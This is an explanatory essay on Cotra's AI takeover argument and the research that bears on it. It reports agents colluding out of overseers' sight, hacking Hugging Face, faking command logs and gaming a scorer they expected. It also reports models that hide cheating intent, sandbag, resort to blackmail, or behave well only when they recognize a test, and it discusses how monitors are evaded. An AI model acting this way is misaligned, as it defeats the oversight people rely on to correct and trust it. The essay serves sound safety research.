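A model with no interest in power would also stop producing warning signs. The penalties remove the impatient schemer, which Magma could have caught, but they do not favor the patient schemer over the harmless model, because both would earn the same reward in the lab. How worrying this is depends on how likely training was to produce a schemer, and Cotra's case for that rests on her wider argument about playing the training game.

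### Does good behavior depend on recognizing tests?

An early experiment showed that adversarial training can fail in roughly the way Cotra described. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave badly only in response to a trigger. Some models, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They found that adversarial training could teach models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior without removing it. Because the researchers planted the behavior themselves, the experiment did not show that ordinary training would produce it.

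Later work studied models without planted triggers. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. The training reduced covert misbehavior in their tests, but the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were being tested. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), misbehavior reliably increased when the researchers removed that awareness. The same paper describes an Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations until researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing an evaluation. Some of the good behavior in these tests therefore depended on the models recognizing a test. The training may still have produced some real improvement, since a model that misbehaves more without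 test awareness can still behave better than it did before the training.

Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced this kind of reasoning through the training of o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored, beyond what the task describes. In one test, the model was not supposed to use code. It considered doing so anyway, noted that its overseers could see the code run, and decided to obey. During reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, which included no alignment tests, the share of such tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

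o3 then went through alignment training before release, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya could compare the model before and after. The results varied widely between tests:

- **An impossible coding task.** Metagaming hardly changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- **A test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose.** Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
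- **A test that tempted the model to falsify a log.** Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

The last result looks like a success, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped expressing its thoughts about oversight. Penalizing such thoughts directly is risky. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalizing a model for reasoning flagged as showing intent to cheat can teach it to hide the intent and keep cheating.

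Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a concern similar to Cotra's about patience. When developers catch misbehavior after release, they turn it into a new test and train until the model passes. Repeating this often enough could favor models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them. Their study does not show this happening. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behavior, so it does not by itself show that a model is scheming.

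More realistic tests would help, but there may be a limit to how realistic they can be. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model that knows this has reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details are. Cotra had worried about opportunities that people could not stage because they did not understand them, but this problem arises even when people understand the opportunity.

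Some tests are already hard to use because models recognize them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

Even when training fixes the failures that researchers know about, others can remain. Anthropic reported substantial progress on tests in which its models had earlier resorted to blackmail. Researchers then explored a broader range of simulated deployments and found other concerning behavior in leading models. A fix may not extend to different situations, so these findings do not show that the models had learned to recognize the blackmail tests.

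### Penalties that follow the model

Developers can update their list of penalties throughout training, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In their main experiment, they trained a language model to reply to people in counseling. A reward model scored each reply by predicting how much psychologists would like it. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one new penalty. A separate model then checked every reply for the listed habits, and the reply lost half a point for each one found.

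Over 200 steps, this process produced 20 penalties for habits such as asking several questions at once or telling patients what they had supposedly realized. At the end, replies from the model trained with penalties showed fewer than two of these habits on average, compared with more than four for a model trained without penalties. The penalties reduced common habits but didn't eliminate them, while some less common habits disappeared within a few steps.

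Habits that no penalty covered could keep spreading. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the evolving penalties, it grew the same way at first and stopped growing only when a penalty explicitly covered the habit.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that favored replies without the bad habits. They then trained the counseling model again from the start. As before, its reward kept rising while the quality of its counseling eventually fell, but the habits it exploited were mostly different.

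This resembles Cotra's claim that a fix changes which acts earn the most reward, but the model still looks for those acts. But the evolving penalties also improved scores on a separate test of simulated counseling sessions, scored from 1 to 6. The model trained with them averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 for the model trained without them.

The comparison with Alex is also limited because these were habits of style that anyone could see in the replies. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone or waiting until nobody would check. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can act only on behavior that has already appeared in the model's output. It would have nothing to penalize in a model that behaved well until it expected to succeed at something worse.

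### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

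Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers. Instead they worked hard to defeat the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scoring worked.

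The prospect of being disqualified led these agents to look for cheating that would pass the check rather than to stop cheating, much as Cotra's argument would predict. But they were not patient in the way she had feared. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. The incident was also not a controlled test of penalties, because it had no comparison group that did not expect the check. The investigation did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training.

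Cotra wrote in August that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. She was not sure people would get another warning as clear, because later groups of agents might hide the evidence better and AI companies might paper over the problem.

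## What targeted countermeasures would have to achieve

To gain by deceiving its evaluators, Alex usually has to know something they don't, and they have to be unable to tell how it intends to use that knowledge. Cotra's *Appendices* describes two ways to prevent this, each of which removes one condition. People could understand what Alex learns at about the time it learns it, or they could work out its intentions.

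Cotra was discussing security flaws, but her reasoning also applies to her example of the medieval Church. Scholars who understood Alex's astronomy would have no reason to reward it for denying that the Earth moves, and those who didn't could still penalize it if they could see that it was telling them what they wanted to hear.

Neither countermeasure would solve everything. Evaluators who know everything Alex knows may still enjoy flattery, and people who can read its intentions still have to act on what they find. Cotra expected some risks to remain even if supervision kept up with AI, though she wrote that "they would be different".

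### Which methods count as targeted

Cotra limited the baseline to techniques already in use on leading models. This excluded feedback on a model's internal computation, such as penalizing a model for taking a long time to answer, on the theory that lying takes more thought. It also excluded advanced versions of debate and amplification, which use AI to help people supervise AI.

Cotra admitted that the boundary between simple and advanced versions of techniques such as amplification and debate was fuzzy. OpenAI's WebGPT arguably already offered a simple form of amplification, because it let people ask an AI questions. A version counted as "advanced" only if models in training would reliably fail to find ways of deceiving their supervisors, so a company could use debate routinely without having a targeted countermeasure. She knew of no strong evidence that anyone could meet this standard.

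### Cotra's list

Cotra listed seven ideas, with only a few sentences on each. She left the detail to Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. His follow-up, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), dropped her assumption that companies would make only a naive safety effort. That December, he summarized some of the main hopes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes.

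The most ambitious idea is to replace HFDT with a training process that developers have strong reason to believe is safe even for arbitrarily powerful models. This would remove the incentive to play the training game. Cotra named no candidate and left open whether such a process would be as practical as HFDT.

A more modest change is to train evaluators to resist manipulation and have them reward Alex mainly for following honest procedures, whatever the results. Alex would then gain less by making a bad result look good. But evaluators would need to understand the procedure and have an accurate record of it. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that over a dozen agents in the Hugging Face incident had helped develop a way to run one command while the record showed another. She and her fellow investigators found faked records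 of this kind in at least 96 transcripts.

Developers could also examine a model's internals, either to select for good motives during training or to decide whether to deploy the finished model. This would address the second requirement directly. Karnofsky thought that if transformative AI was less than a decade away, researchers had about an even chance of learning to detect, for example, that a model's statements contradicted its internal beliefs. (He disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic, which does this kind of research.) He also warned that if developers penalize models whose internals look dangerous, they may end up with models whose internals only look safe, though he guessed that this would be a good deal harder for a model than behaving deceptively. Examining internals only to decide about deployment puts less pressure on a model to disguise them, but developers must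 still decide what to do when a model fails.

Another proposal is to use adversarial training against takeover attempts, since ordinary training can't penalize a takeover that succeeds. One model would be rewarded for inventing situations that convince another model it could seize control, and training would select against models that tried to. Nobody has shown how to tell whether a capable model believes such a situation is real.

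Cotra also suggested training only models too weak to take control, and asking them for help with alignment or with a strong international ban on deploying stronger ones. This would lower the stakes without making the models honest, so people would still have to judge whether the advice was sound. Karnofsky described several ways to limit a model. Developers could reward it for writing the code a particular person would write, which leaves less room for surprising plans than rewarding whatever code achieves a goal. They could also try to make it short-sighted, or keep it ignorant of human psychology. He expected models without these limits to be more powerful eventually, and warned that an AI able to do safety research could probably also speed up research on more capable AI. It is also hard to know which models are weak enough. Cotra said in the interview that there are no good bounds on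 what current systems can do, because models quickly solve the solvable test problems and people usually learn little from the impossible ones.

Better computer security would make it harder for a model to alter its rewards or its training updates, though Cotra claimed this only for "moderately powerful" systems. Models could propose security improvements for people to verify, provided that they couldn't use the flaws they found to break out. A model might not report a flaw it could use later. Karnofsky suggested that this would be less likely if developers rewarded the model only for finding and patching flaws, because it would then gain more by reporting one than by doing almost anything else. If several such models competed, each would also risk another reporting the flaw first.

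The last idea is to have different kinds of models check one another after deployment. Some would predict signs of a takeover, such as what security cameras in data centers will show, and others would earn reward for exposing takeover plans. This is meant for the stage of Cotra's story when people can no longer follow what the copies of Alex are doing. It fails if the models cooperate against people, so Karnofsky suggested making them different enough that they would struggle to coordinate. The Hugging Face agents cooperated readily, but they ran on the same model, so their behavior is weak evidence of how different models would act. In the same investigation, Cotra's team depended on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, and she said they had no protection against it deliberately doing poor work or lying.

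### Debate and amplification

Debate and amplification are attempts to meet the requirement that people keep up. In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a person judges. Each side attacks a specific part of the other's case, then a specific part of the reply, until they disagree only about a question the judge can easily answer. Cotra's examples were whether ice floats in water and whether giraffes are generally bigger than dogs.

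In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to AI assistants. A model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and can serve as a better assistant in the next round. Karnofsky described a similar method for programming, in which a slow AI considers hundreds of possibilities for each line of code and a fast AI learns to imitate its choices.

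In 2022, Cotra didn't know whether anyone could break a question like "Is this action helpful, honest, and harmless?" into parts that simple. The only systematic study of debate she knew of, which used people in place of AI models, had concluded that dishonest debaters often have a winning strategy. She also worried that if a model can acquire knowledge much more easily than it can explain it, debate would need more data or computation than baseline HFDT, and companies would be tempted to cut corners.

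*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the main obstacle as the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent can't easily refute. For example, an argument might have 100 steps, one of them false, with neither the honest debater nor the judge able to tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't show where the error is. A judge who picks one step at random and checks it thoroughly will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100.

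Prover-estimator debate, a variant of debate, is a partial answer in theory. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), it lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent. But the proof relies on assumptions about how stable the argument is, and important real questions may not satisfy them.

Experiments with debate have given mixed results. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bears on Cotra's worry about cost, since AI judges would be the cheap way to run debates on the scale that training requires. The same paper cites work in which training against a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds less exploitation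 of the scorer with debate than with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the scoring. It leaves to future work any effect on deception or scheming, as well as the "fuzzy" tasks that have no automatic measure of success, where Cotra thought evaluators were easiest to mislead.

Cotra was more hopeful in the comments under *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* than in the post. She said she had deliberately chosen naive strategies, and that carefully constructed versions of debate and amplification could make "a significant difference". She thought researchers could test these techniques by "sandwiching", in which non-experts use them to supervise a model that knows more about a subject than they do, and experts then check how well the non-experts did.

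Cotra did not think debate had to work perfectly to be useful. If it caught problems that ordinary feedback missed, models could become smarter before they became dangerous, and people could put those smarter models to use. Asking several versions of a model the same question could also help, as could studying which styles of argument tend to persuade people of true things more than false ones. She expected dishonesty to keep some advantage in reward. But reducing that advantage is much easier than eliminating it, and she thought a smaller advantage, combined with progress on reading models' internals, might be enough for training to favor honesty.

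### Why passing tests proves little

Developers also need to know whether a countermeasure has worked. If researchers train out bad behavior and eventually stop finding any, the models may be safe or may have learned to anticipate the tests. Cotra warned that optimists and pessimists could cite the same evidence for years without agreeing on which had happened.

Bayes' rule shows why. Compare a safe model with one that is gaming its tests:

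odds of safe to gaming after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | safe) / *P*(pass | gaming)

If both kinds of model always pass, the last fraction is 1, and no number of tests changes the odds between them. Tests help when the gaming model sometimes fails. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, while the safe model never fails. The gaming model then has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so a clean record multiplies the odds of safety by about 2.7. A more capable gaming model would fail less often, so the same record would raise the odds by less.

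The most informative test would give a model a real chance to take over, but nobody can safely do that, and a capable model may recognize a staged chance as fake. Developers therefore can't rely on testing alone and also need some evidence about why a model behaves well.

### How well auditors find hidden behavior

Researchers can test their methods for finding such evidence by hiding something in a model themselves. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave language models 14 hidden behaviors. One model subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests, another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and a third hides weaknesses in the reward functions it writes.

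They instilled each behavior by training either on chats that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or those examples plus penalties for confessing. The combinations produced 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

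| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw-text prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many openings for the model's own answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Adjusting the models toward honesty hurt the investigation because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads. Other tools for examining internals helped somewhat on the easiest models. On models that had learned not to confess under the harsher method, the investigator did worse on average with these tools than with chat alone. The most difficult models had learned their behavior from demonstrations and been penalized for confessing. On these, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat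 by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool for reading the model's internals picked up activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled team could probably find more than these numbers suggest.

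The test was easier than a real audit in other respects. The investigator knew there was a planted behavior to find, and it had ten guesses. A company auditing a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behavior from such narrow training may be easier to detect than behavior that emerges more diffusely. Current auditing can expose some concealed problems, but failing to find one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

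### What would change Cotra's mind

Cotra said the main thing that would change her mind was a flaw in her argument. Someone might show, for example, that training favors harmless habits strongly enough to outweigh the extra reward for gaming, or that Alex, her hypothetical AI, would carry habits, rather than goals, from the lab into deployment. Experiments could also change her mind if researchers repeatedly predicted correctly how training falls short of maximizing reward.

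Cotra found it hard to name a simpler experiment because models in 2022 understood too little of their situation to play the training game. She compared researchers to aliens who are expecting a human spaceship and experiment on mice to find out whether humans are dangerous. A commenter, Shiroe, found this attitude alarming because machine-learning researchers settle questions by experiment. Cotra replied that she thought most of the technical work needed to reduce takeover risk was empirical. She had trouble thinking of an experiment whose result would make her comfortable with plain HFDT and that people who disagreed with her would also accept as a fair test.

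In another reply she described an experiment she would take seriously. Researchers would train a model to pursue red things, then reward it heavily for pursuing blue ones, and see whether it kept pursuing red. If it did, she would find it more plausible that a model could stay honest when lying earned more reward. The constitution experiment by Khursheed and colleagues comes close to this test. In that experiment the earlier training only delayed the harmful behavior, so the result gives her little reason to change her mind.

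### What Cotra recommends now

In the 2026 interview, Cotra offered remedies that she described as a minimum. The first is to remove training tasks that reward cheating. Companies tend to keep these tasks and add penalties elsewhere, which she called more fragile because training then pushes the model both to find cheats and to avoid getting caught. For the same reason, she opposed a suggestion she had heard in Washington to simply punish models for bad behavior. Removing the tasks fits her original argument because it leaves fewer cases in which deceit is rewarded.

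She also wants companies to monitor training closely but keep the monitoring separate from the reward. Models still do much of their reasoning in English, so monitors that read it give people some access to the models' intentions, unless training against the monitors teaches the models to hide them.

Even deleting the bad examples can have this effect. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training attempts, the monitor catches 90, and the company discards those and continues training. The model still earns reward for the ten that the monitor missed. Cotra would use the discovery to find and repair the faulty tasks, and perhaps restart training from a point before the cheating began. She acknowledged that some selection would remain, because a company that shelves a misbehaving model and tries another method may just end up with a method that doesn't reveal the problem. But she thought this pressure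 was much weaker than the pressure from direct training.

Outsiders can't currently tell whether companies follow such rules. Cotra proposed that companies publish their training principles, including how they choose tasks and check them for ways to cheat, and let outside experts verify the details. Her interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets. She answered that auditors could see the details without publishing them, and that society might decide to require more disclosure. METR, where she works, has been testing assessments inside companies, but it has no formal authority and depends on the companies' agreement.

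These measures would not let people understand everything a model learns, and reading its reasoning reveals its intentions only while that reasoning remains legible and honest. Cotra called the measures a first step and expected many of METR's methods to fail with superintelligent systems. She hoped outside assessors could at least tell when the methods had failed, so that society could decide whether to pause.
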